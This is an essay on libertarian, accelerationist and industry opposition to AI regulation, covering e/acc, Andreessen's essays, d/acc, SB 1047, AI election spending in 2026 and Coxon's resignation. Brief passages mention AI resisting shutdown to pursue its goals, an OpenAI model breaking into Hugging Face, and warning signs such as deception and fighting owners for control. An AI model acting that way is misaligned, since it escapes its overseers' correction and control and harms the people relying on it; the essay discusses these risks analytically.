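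Some self-described libertarians accused him of calling for violence. He replied that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to prison, and that a serious treaty may lead to sanctions or war. He thought an honest advocate should admit this so that opponents could argue that the policy was not worth the force or the risk of war. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force: he opposed laws that restrict house building, but did not think they entitled anyone to shoot a city councillor. He denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He meant that allies should be ready to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

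His reply shows that critics cannot reject the proposal just because it involves force, unless they also reject law. But most libertarians accept force only against people who have started or threatened it, and a company that trains a model has attacked nobody. Yudkowsky could answer that a project likely to kill everyone threatens them all, as a man building a bomb in a terraced house threatens his neighbours. If he is right about the odds, even a minimal state should intervene, but if the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the airstrike would itself be aggression. Libertarian theory does not settle how likely disaster must be to justify force. The philosopher Robert Nozick struggled with risky acts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and left the threshold open.

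A worldwide ban would also need the powers that the cypherpunks had fought. Officials would have to know who owned the chips and what ran on them, and in practice someone would have to make armies comply too. Libertarians had feared such a policy since at least 2003, when Sandberg warned of armed raids on AI developers, and Yudkowsky had now described it in detail.

The proposed airstrikes also alarmed people who weren't libertarians. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, one reader cited them as a reason to reject "naive utilitarianism", in which a large enough benefit can justify almost anything.

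### Extinction against tyranny

The letter provoked a long argument on The Motte, the forum where members had complained that companies confused safety with politeness. The member who started the thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023* thought a pause would give the state time to catch up and "subjugate this tech". He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at less than 10% over a century, and called that "okay for me". Another member thought an eternal tyranny run through an obedient AI would be barely better than extinction, and so preferred full-speed development.

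Others with similar fears came to different conclusions. One member said his "libertarian side" wanted to buy as many graphics cards as he could afford. He thought life under a selfish owner of a superhuman AI would still be much better than death, but he also pointed out that every additional project is another chance for somebody to lose control, and he took neither side on the pause. Another member wanted more time, even if getting it made a lasting totalitarian state substantially more likely.

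Supporters and opponents of a pause disagreed partly about values. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but increase the risk of permanent tyranny by 10. Someone who considers tyranny 90% as bad as extinction should oppose the pause, because the added risk of tyranny is as bad as 9 points of extinction risk. Someone who considers tyranny 20% as bad should support it, because the added risk is equivalent to only 2 points. More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement unless it greatly changed one of the two risk estimates.

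Another member wanted to get rid of AI altogether or, failing that, to ban closed models and subsidise open ones. He objected mainly to a few people controlling the technology. Members of The Motte are pseudonymous and fond of argument, so the thread doesn't show how common each view was. It does show that the dispute divided people who shared a distrust of government. One commenter at first doubted that Sandberg himself had signed the letter, then noticed that he had.

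Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* made a simpler argument, citing failed prophecies. In 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s. Ehrlich was plainly wrong. The case against Russell is weaker, because he allowed a 25% chance of survival, and anyone alive to check a prediction of extinction will find it has not come true. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom, but they do not show that the risk is near zero. The magazine preferred OpenAI's approach of releasing weaker systems and learning from the results, which works only if errors are survivable.

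### The doctrine of effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. He wrote as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, until Forbes identified him in December 2023. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people responded to the announcement by asking what e/acc was. That July, he and another pseudonymous writer answered them. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argued in roughly these steps:

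1. Matter that receives a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and use it up.
2. Life spreads because more organisms capture more energy, and intelligence helps them find it.
3. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. A system adapts faster when it contains more variety, and central control reduces variety.
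5. People should therefore follow "the will of the universe" and help the process to accelerate.

They took the first step from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the tendency dissipative adaptation. England built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with that of the same process in reverse:

P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. When a billiard ball with one joule of energy rolls to a stop at room temperature, ΔS/k is more than 10²⁰, so nobody will ever see the cloth return the energy and set the ball rolling. England extended this result to compare the chances of two outcomes. The outcome that uses up more energy is more likely, but only if three other factors are equal, including how easily each process could reverse.

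*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but finds little in it that predicts the future of civilisation. Sunlight that reaches the Earth ends up as heat whether it passes through a forest or falls on bare rock. Mercury receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, and nothing lives there. England's result also requires a continuing supply of usable energy from outside the system. The universe as a whole has no known supply of this kind, so it is hard to attribute such a "will" to it.

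The fourth step relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness, because the less fit leave fewer descendants. Markets work similarly when badly run companies go bankrupt and better ones replace them. But if one company's AI killed everyone, no better company would be left to replace it. Variety therefore helps with mistakes that stay local but not with those that kill everyone, a distinction Wood later put to More as one between harm and ruin.

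Even if the physics were right, the last step of the argument would not follow, because a natural tendency does not create a duty. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed younger living things. The LessWrong essay observes that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", which people did not feel bound to respect. It adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If acceleration were a law of that kind, it would happen without a movement to promote it.

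Verdon could drop the claim of duty and say only that people who want civilisation to last should let it grow and adapt. This is more reasonable, but the argument then depends on whether faster AI development makes civilisation safer, a factual question that thermodynamics does not settle.

### What Verdon took from Land, and how he differs from the extropians

Verdon's picture of capitalism comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capital as an intelligence that was assembling itself out of human society. In his 1994 text "Meltdown", he called the result a "technocapital singularity" and wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the idea of capitalism as intelligence and uses "technocapital singularity" for the limit of the process. Verdon kept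 Land's lack of attachment to the human form but made the tone cheerful. He also borrowed from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who proposed online communities that would become "network states". Verdon liked the idea because many such states could compete for members.

Some extropians found e/acc familiar. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Giulio Prisco, who had called himself an extropian since the 1990s, wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He liked its libertarianism and thought it was about everything the old mailing lists used to discuss, from nanotechnology to space. He had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none, though one of his readers objected that e/acc seemed utilitarian.

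That reader had noticed a real difference. The extropian principles start with individuals and their right to direct their own lives, while Verdon and bayeslord start with civilisation and judge arrangements by how well they help it grow. They value freedom to experiment because it keeps civilisation adaptable. An extropian could defend a person's right to live slowly and modestly for its own sake, but Verdon and bayeslord's argument supports that right only if it helps civilisation adapt.

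Extropianism and e/acc differ more on human survival. Many extropians hoped to leave their biological bodies or, like More, to merge with machines, but they wanted to survive the change themselves. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Machines that replaced people without preserving anyone would defeat the purpose of extropianism, but might still count as progress under the *Notes*.

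Verdon and bayeslord opposed central planning for reasons similar to More's, in effect restating his argument from Hayek in the language of control theory. More, however, left courts a substantial role and rejected passive faith in outside forces as a substitute for effort. Verdon and bayeslord asked readers to have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and did not explain who should compensate the people it injures.

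### Andreessen's two essays

The investor Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, he promised every child an endlessly patient AI tutor and then addressed a series of common fears.

He called the fear of extinction a category error. In his view, AI is computer code that people own and control, evolution never gave it a drive to survive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. But an AI could be dangerous without being alive, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was not alive. A chess program isn't alive either, yet it protects its king because it cannot win without it. An AI with some other goal could resist being switched off because it could not achieve that goal once it was off.

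Andreessen also asked what observation would prove the people who predict extinction wrong, though he did not say what would prove his own confidence wrong. The challenge is fair, because a prediction compatible with every possible result is uninformative. Researchers can partly meet it by testing whether models deceive their users or resist shutdown, and whether these faults become rarer as methods improve.

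Andreessen explained support for AI regulation with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which Baptists supported bans on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported them because they sold it illegally. He cast the sincere believers in AI catastrophe as the Baptists and the heads of large companies as the bootleggers, who would welcome rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. The comparison is a good reason to check who gains from each clause of a law, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The same suspicion also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in companies that would have to obey the rules.

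He answered other fears more briefly. He argued that rules against harmful speech always expand. He also argued that machines don't cause lasting unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which other workers must produce. That has been true of past machines, but might not be true of machines that can also do the new jobs. He accepted that criminals would misuse AI, and proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

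Andreessen thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI and use it for authoritarian control. He wanted American companies to move as fast as possible, with government help. Max More had made a similar case for open societies in 2000, and both arguments have the same weakness, because winning the race does not help if the winner cannot control the system. Andreessen's plan also gives the state a direct interest in the strongest AI companies, which would alarm a strict libertarian.

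His second essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", appeared in October. In it, he argued that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because populations are shrinking in many countries and resources are limited. He then repeated Hayek's case for markets and cited the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else. This is strong evidence that society gains from innovation, but a company that receives a small share of the benefits may also bear a small share of the damage, and so take more risk than the public would choose.

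Andreessen went further than More on the harm of delay. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". Libertarians usually distinguish killing people from failing to save them. Without that distinction, anyone who kept money that could have paid for a stranger's medicine would be a murderer too, and the state would have a strong case for taking the money. Andreessen's claim therefore undermines the moral theory behind markets, which the manifesto praises in its most libertarian passages.

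He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among them. A reader who accepted this list would see a chatbot's refusals and a treaty on superhuman AI as parts of one campaign. His "patron saints" included Hayek, Land and both people who wrote the *Notes*.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) criticize the economics that he shares with e/acc. They are more troubled by its "blind faith in markets" than by its faith in technology, and argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth at people's expense. They propose capping resource use and treating AI as common property. Someone can share their worry about incentives without accepting these remedies, which would require the kind of central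 decisions that Hayek thought nobody knew enough to make.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had made life far better and that delaying it does harm, but considered AI an exception because it could create minds that displace people as the most powerful beings on Earth. He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

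Buterin's main idea is that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. Where defence is easy, small communities can protect themselves without a powerful ruler. He gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent. Cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software with mathematically proven security could have a similar effect, because they reduce the damage from attacks without putting anyone in charge. By November 2024, when Buterin and Hanson appeared together on Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), the programme also covered brain technology and decentralised AI.

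Building better defences answers part of the libertarian complaint, since it reduces danger without a world authority. This approach works less well for general AI, because the same model can repair a security flaw or exploit it. The defences also might not hold against a system much more intelligent than the people who built them.

Buterin took this problem seriously enough to consider development limits. In January 2025 he proposed stronger liability and, if that was not enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would run only if they received fresh digital signatures each week from several international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so officials could not exempt their own army or punish a single company. This design limits the discretion that libertarians fear, but it still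 requires control over hardware everywhere, which Yudkowsky had also asked for.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson opposed the pause for reasons unrelated to thermodynamics. In a passage that Reason quotes from its May 2023 issue, he argued that future AIs may fail in new ways and need new controls, but asked why anyone should design those controls "before we know much about those failure modes". This argument follows from his position in the 2008 debate that AI would improve gradually, because regulators can safely wait for real failures only if it does.

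He did not rely only on waiting. In 2023 he also proposed a formula for the damages that an AI's owner should pay when something goes wrong:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would set, with F greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs that contributed, out of a list of eight that includes self-improvement, deliberate deception and fighting the owner for control. If M were $1 million and F were 3, an incident that showed four of the signs but hurt nobody would cost the owner $1 million × 3⁴, or $81 million. Companies would therefore pay heavily for near misses, which partly overcomes the problem that nobody can sue after an extinction. The formula still works only if near misses come first and somebody detects them.

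Hanson's other objection, made in an essay for Quillette that April, was more philosophical. He argued that much fear of AI is fear of the future. Our biological descendants will also become more capable than we are, hold values we would dislike and escape our control, yet we do not usually think this entitles us to restrain them. He saw AIs as another kind of descendant and preferred to rely on shared laws to keep the peace, as rich and poor or young and old already do. Critics can reply that a gradual change of values over generations differs greatly from a violent takeover during their own lifetimes. Hanson does not welcome a violent takeover either, but he thinks it unlikely, so the disagreement is again about how suddenly one system could overpower the rest.

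### Verdon's position in 2026

In a Manifold podcast interview recorded at a rationalist venue in Berkeley and released in July 2026, Verdon recalled that "Every AI lab was a doomer lab" when he arrived in the area. He said he had thought the area needed an opposing ideology but now hoped for a synthesis of the two.

Much of the 2022 doctrine remains. He still considers the capture of free energy a better measure of progress than happiness because physicists can measure it, whereas he says suffering is not an objective quantity. That free energy can be measured does not show that capturing it is worth pursuing. He thinks that people who stay as they are will eventually die out, while others will merge with machines or give way to them, and he says he is "at peace with all these paths". When the host asked about people who do not want humans to disappear, he said he understood the wish but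 that one had to step back from it.

Verdon has also adopted Land's idea of "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a belief that makes itself true. He argues that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely, and that threats to bomb data centres could give future machines a reason to fight. The second point has some force, since an AI that expected an attack might prepare for one. But thinking about disasters can also help prevent them, as when engineers make bridges safer by studying how they collapse. Verdon told his host, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", which is hard to reconcile with his fear that pessimists might stop it.

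Verdon's account of machine motives is more careful than Andreessen's. He said that present systems have little interest in their own survival because they start up, do some work and shut down, but he accepted that people could build systems with a strong interest in it. He would respond by arranging for humans and machines to benefit from each other, as people do when they trade. LessWrong members debated the same hope in 2010. Verdon did not explain why a machine much stronger than humans would keep trading with them.

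He now most fears a large gap in AI power that could let one company or country predict and dominate everyone else. He supports open-source AI as what he calls an imperfect way to spread the technology, and he opposes any merger of AI companies with the state. He also suspects that warnings of doom serve regulatory capture. These views put him closer to the cypherpunks and Buterin than the cosmic language of 2022 suggests.

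The two men debated in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm, where they compared their views on open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin compared control of the best AI by a single company or state to a nuclear monopoly, while Verdon argued that competition spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it. They share much the same concern about concentrated power, but Verdon wants to speed up AI development in response, while Buterin wants to be able to slow it down.

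## How did the opposition become organised politics?

While Verdon was promoting acceleration online, he sat on the board of Alliance for the Future, a lobbying group in Washington. Its chairman was Perry Metzger, who had started the extropian mailing list in 1991. The group set out in 2024 to "oppose the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. Alliance for the Future is the most direct link between the extropian list and organised lobbying, but investors and AI executives soon spent far more on the same cause. By 2026 opponents of AI regulation had a well-funded election committee and allies in the White House, and supporters of regulation were spending about as much on elections as opponents were.

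### Alliance for the Future

Brian Chau, the essayist who founded and directed the Alliance for the Future, published its manifesto in early 2024. In it, the Alliance opposed all three kinds of restriction. It rejected licences and new agencies for AI developers, which it regarded as regulatory capture. It wanted incentives for companies to publish their models. It also called AI "the Free Speech Issue of the Decade" and blamed government policy for the political bias in Google's Gemini. As evidence, it cited a passage in which Google mentioned President Biden's executive order on AI. But that passage is about how Google picked outside groups to test the model, and it does not show that the order caused Gemini to produce pictures of black Nazi soldiers.

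The Alliance's main proposal was to punish harmful acts and leave the technology alone. When someone writes a C++ program to commit fraud, the police arrest the fraudster, not other C++ programmers or the language's inventors. This approach works well for crimes that society can survive and investigate. Governments also require licences where punishment alone works badly, as with explosives, because arresting a bomber after an attack does not save the victims. The proposal also does not cover accidents, because they involve no crime, and accidents were what Yudkowsky had feared since 2003.

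In its manifesto, the Alliance approvingly quoted Peter Thiel's warning against "the notion that technology has a momentum or will of its own". Yet Verdon, one of its board members, had built effective accelerationism on something close to that notion. The Alliance had a practical reason to side with Thiel, since lobbying is pointless if nothing can stop progress.

Little is known about who funded the Alliance. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby without publishing its donors' names. It asked readers of the manifesto for money. Chau has since left the Alliance.

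### The fight over SB 1047

The Alliance's first big campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill that Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to Fortune (2024), it would have made AI companies test their systems and add safeguards so that nobody could use them to bring down the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, the main funder in effective altruism.

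The Alliance told supporters that the bill would create an agency with "police powers" that could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, a hostile profile of Chau, called these claims false. The jail claim had a small basis in fact, because early drafts required developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, so a developer could have been prosecuted for lying to the state, but not for doing research. Reason published an article by Chau against the bill.

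Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, made a more careful case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He objected that the bill would make developers liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. Since a company cannot block misuse of a model after publishing its weights, he expected the bill to gradually eliminate the most advanced open models. He also disliked how the bill came about, arguing that effective altruists had long-standing ties to Wiener through their support for house building, and that people who draft such laws often end up with jobs enforcing them.

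In August Wiener amended the bill. KQED reported that the amendments removed a planned oversight division and no longer let the state's attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau admitted that the bill had improved, but said a new Board of Frontier Models was the same division under another name. He also claimed that the remaining fines would bankrupt any individual or small company, though few of them spend $100 million on training a model.

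The amendments brought the bill closer to what Max More had advocated since 2004, which was for courts to make companies pay for foreseeable harm. Companies would still have had to write safety plans in advance, which More's approach does not require. But much of the opposition was to the liability itself. Ball could answer that the common law usually blames the criminal and not the toolmaker. That rule is reasonable for simple tools like hammers, but it gives developers little legal reason to consider misuse before they publish a model they can never recall.

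Opponents also said that large AI companies were behind the bill and wanted to shut out competitors. Scott Alexander, who told the supporters' side on Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Musk's xAI supported it, and so did Anthropic after Wiener made changes it wanted. Alexander thought this proved the accusation "exactly wrong". The three companies' opposition refutes the idea that the industry as a whole wrote the bill to protect itself, but a law can still help one large company while others oppose it.

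Both sides claimed public support. Opponents published a poll with a loaded question. Supporters then worked with critics on a fairer wording, and Californians who were asked that version backed the bill by 62% to 25%. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. Alexander did not believe him, because nobody in the debate had wanted tighter rules for small models. He suspected that rich donors had influenced Newsom, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped the governor survive a recall election. Alexander relied on anonymous supporters of the bill for much of this account, and he offered no direct evidence that Conway changed Newsom's mind.

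The Alliance's effect is hard to separate from that of its allies. Andreessen Horowitz ran a louder campaign, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

### Allies in the White House

After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, opponents of regulation gained positions in government. Trump made David Sacks, an investor who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI policy. Ball spent several months in the White House science office and helped write the administration's AI plan.

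The opponents' main domestic aim was to stop states from passing bills like SB 1047. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Fortune (2025) reported that people who later funded a new election committee had supported the moratorium.

California passed a milder successor to SB 1047 that September. It mainly requires large developers to report on their safety practices. AI companies still opposed it because they saw it as a first step towards heavier rules. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, heard that the White House saw it as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband grants from states that kept such laws.

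The campaign against state laws also offended many conservatives. The Daily Signal (2026), a conservative news site, reported that the White House had tried at least twice to block state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and in Florida. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Heritage Foundation and several family groups formed a coalition, Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million pushing for tougher rules. The White House sent Congress its own framework for AI that month. *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), from the campaign group Demand Progress, said that by June Trump and congressional leaders were again pushing for a law to stop states from enforcing AI rules. But according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three main frontier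 AI bills before Congress in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

Libertarians have arguments on both sides of this question. Software made in one state sells in all of them, so California can in effect regulate the whole country, and Ball compared its legislature with the European Union's regulators. A single light federal rule would prevent that. But in his principles, More favoured decentralised power, and fifty states trying different laws would produce some of the evidence he thought central planners lack. A federal ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them gives companies more freedom but concentrates power in Washington, where a later government could use it to impose heavy rules on everyone.

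### Two networks of money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Such a committee may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to Citation Needed, a publication that tracks such spending, it passes money to two other committees, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Leading the Future copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, and shares a strategist with it. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, advertises for federal rules in place of state ones.

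Most of the money came from very few people. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). No source connects most of these donors with the extropians.

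Supporters of regulation built a rival network, Public First. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs and had received $20 million from Anthropic by July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Such a condition has limited effect, because a group that covers its other expenses with one donation can spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

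By late June, "pro-safety" committees had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" committees $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The safety side was also less open about its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that Leading the Future names everyone who gives to its super PAC, while Public First channels much of its money through a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. That is hard to defend for groups that want AI companies to disclose more.

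### The elections of 2026

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.1 million did little to change votes in Congress, though it may have been more effective as a warning to other legislators.

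By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. A high win rate is weak evidence of a committee's influence if it mostly backs favourites. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) challenged a similar claim by Fairshake, which said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

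In the autumn, AI committees avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, and campaign finance experts told him the industry had realised how unpopular it was. The industry usually lost the competitive races it did enter, and so did some of its opponents. The table gives results from Stan and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

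| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
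| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |

Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million over the cycle, most of it before November. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", and even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

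Voters' opinion of AI regulation is only one possible explanation for the election results. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The voters who were angry about AI were often thinking of data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits opposition to data centres with shaping important races. A person can vote against a data centre because of the noise or the electricity bill without having any view on superhuman AI. The elections show that money did not make the industry's position popular, but they are weak evidence that the public has adopted Yudkowsky's position.

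### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's proposal

On 8 September 2026, two months before the vote, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His resignation brought the fear of extinction to a much larger audience. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

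Companies usually deny such charges, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

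Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, thought that Coxon had spent only a few months at Anthropic and wanted harder evidence of what he had seen there. That is a fair complaint, since the thread reports insiders' opinions rather than measurements. Hubinger's reply does at least confirm that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already backed it in an open letter in July. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the laws he wanted. Leading developers would have to assess risks, admit outside testers and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company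 would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, so his plan was far weaker than the ban Yudkowsky had asked for in 2023.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had accused Anthropic of the same strategy in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned. The plan's 90-day wait counts against the charge. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead if the wait did not bind Chinese companies. Smaller American developers might still find the testing harder to afford than Anthropic would, but whether they would have to do it depends on where Congress set the threshold.

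### Who drove the backlash?

Within days of Coxon's thread, many accounts on X were attacking people who warned about AI. Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon message in favour of "Americanism, not effective altruism". The argument had moved far from the one on the extropian list, where critics of the Sysop had asked how one computer could know everybody's preferences.

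For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that the testing organisation METR is suspect, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for some time, but each became much more common after the resignation and Amodei's first essay.

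Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Alliance for the Future and *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. He concluded that critics who accused the safety movement of running a paid influence campaign could be accused of the same thing.

Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies for breaking safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. That is a reason to check his work, and its main weakness is how he chose the accounts. He selected them because they were pushing the narrative, so the study cannot show what share of all critics have industry ties. For example, if 5,000 people attacked AI safety that month, and 50 of them worked for the industry and posted all day as part of their job, those 50 might make up most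 of a list of the 60 busiest accounts despite being only 1% of the critics.

The timing is also ambiguous. A coordinated campaign would produce a sudden rise in nine arguments at once, but unconnected people also respond to the same news on the same day. Payments, shared drafts or instructions would be better evidence of coordination. Johnston himself found heavy posting by people with no known industry tie, such as the health blogger Mike Adams, and by a few on the left who dismiss talk of extinction as company hype. In 2004, when there was no AI industry to pay him, More was already making the argument from liability. Johnston's evidence supports the narrower claim that people with money or office at stake gave old arguments much greater reach.

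### A government that withdrew two models

The coalition's hardest problem was that its own side, the Trump administration, restricted the release of AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

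The cypherpunks had fought export rules on PGP, which survived because copies were already abroad. Anthropic's models were on servers the company controlled, so the government could have them switched off with a single order to the company. This gave libertarians a new reason to favour open weights.

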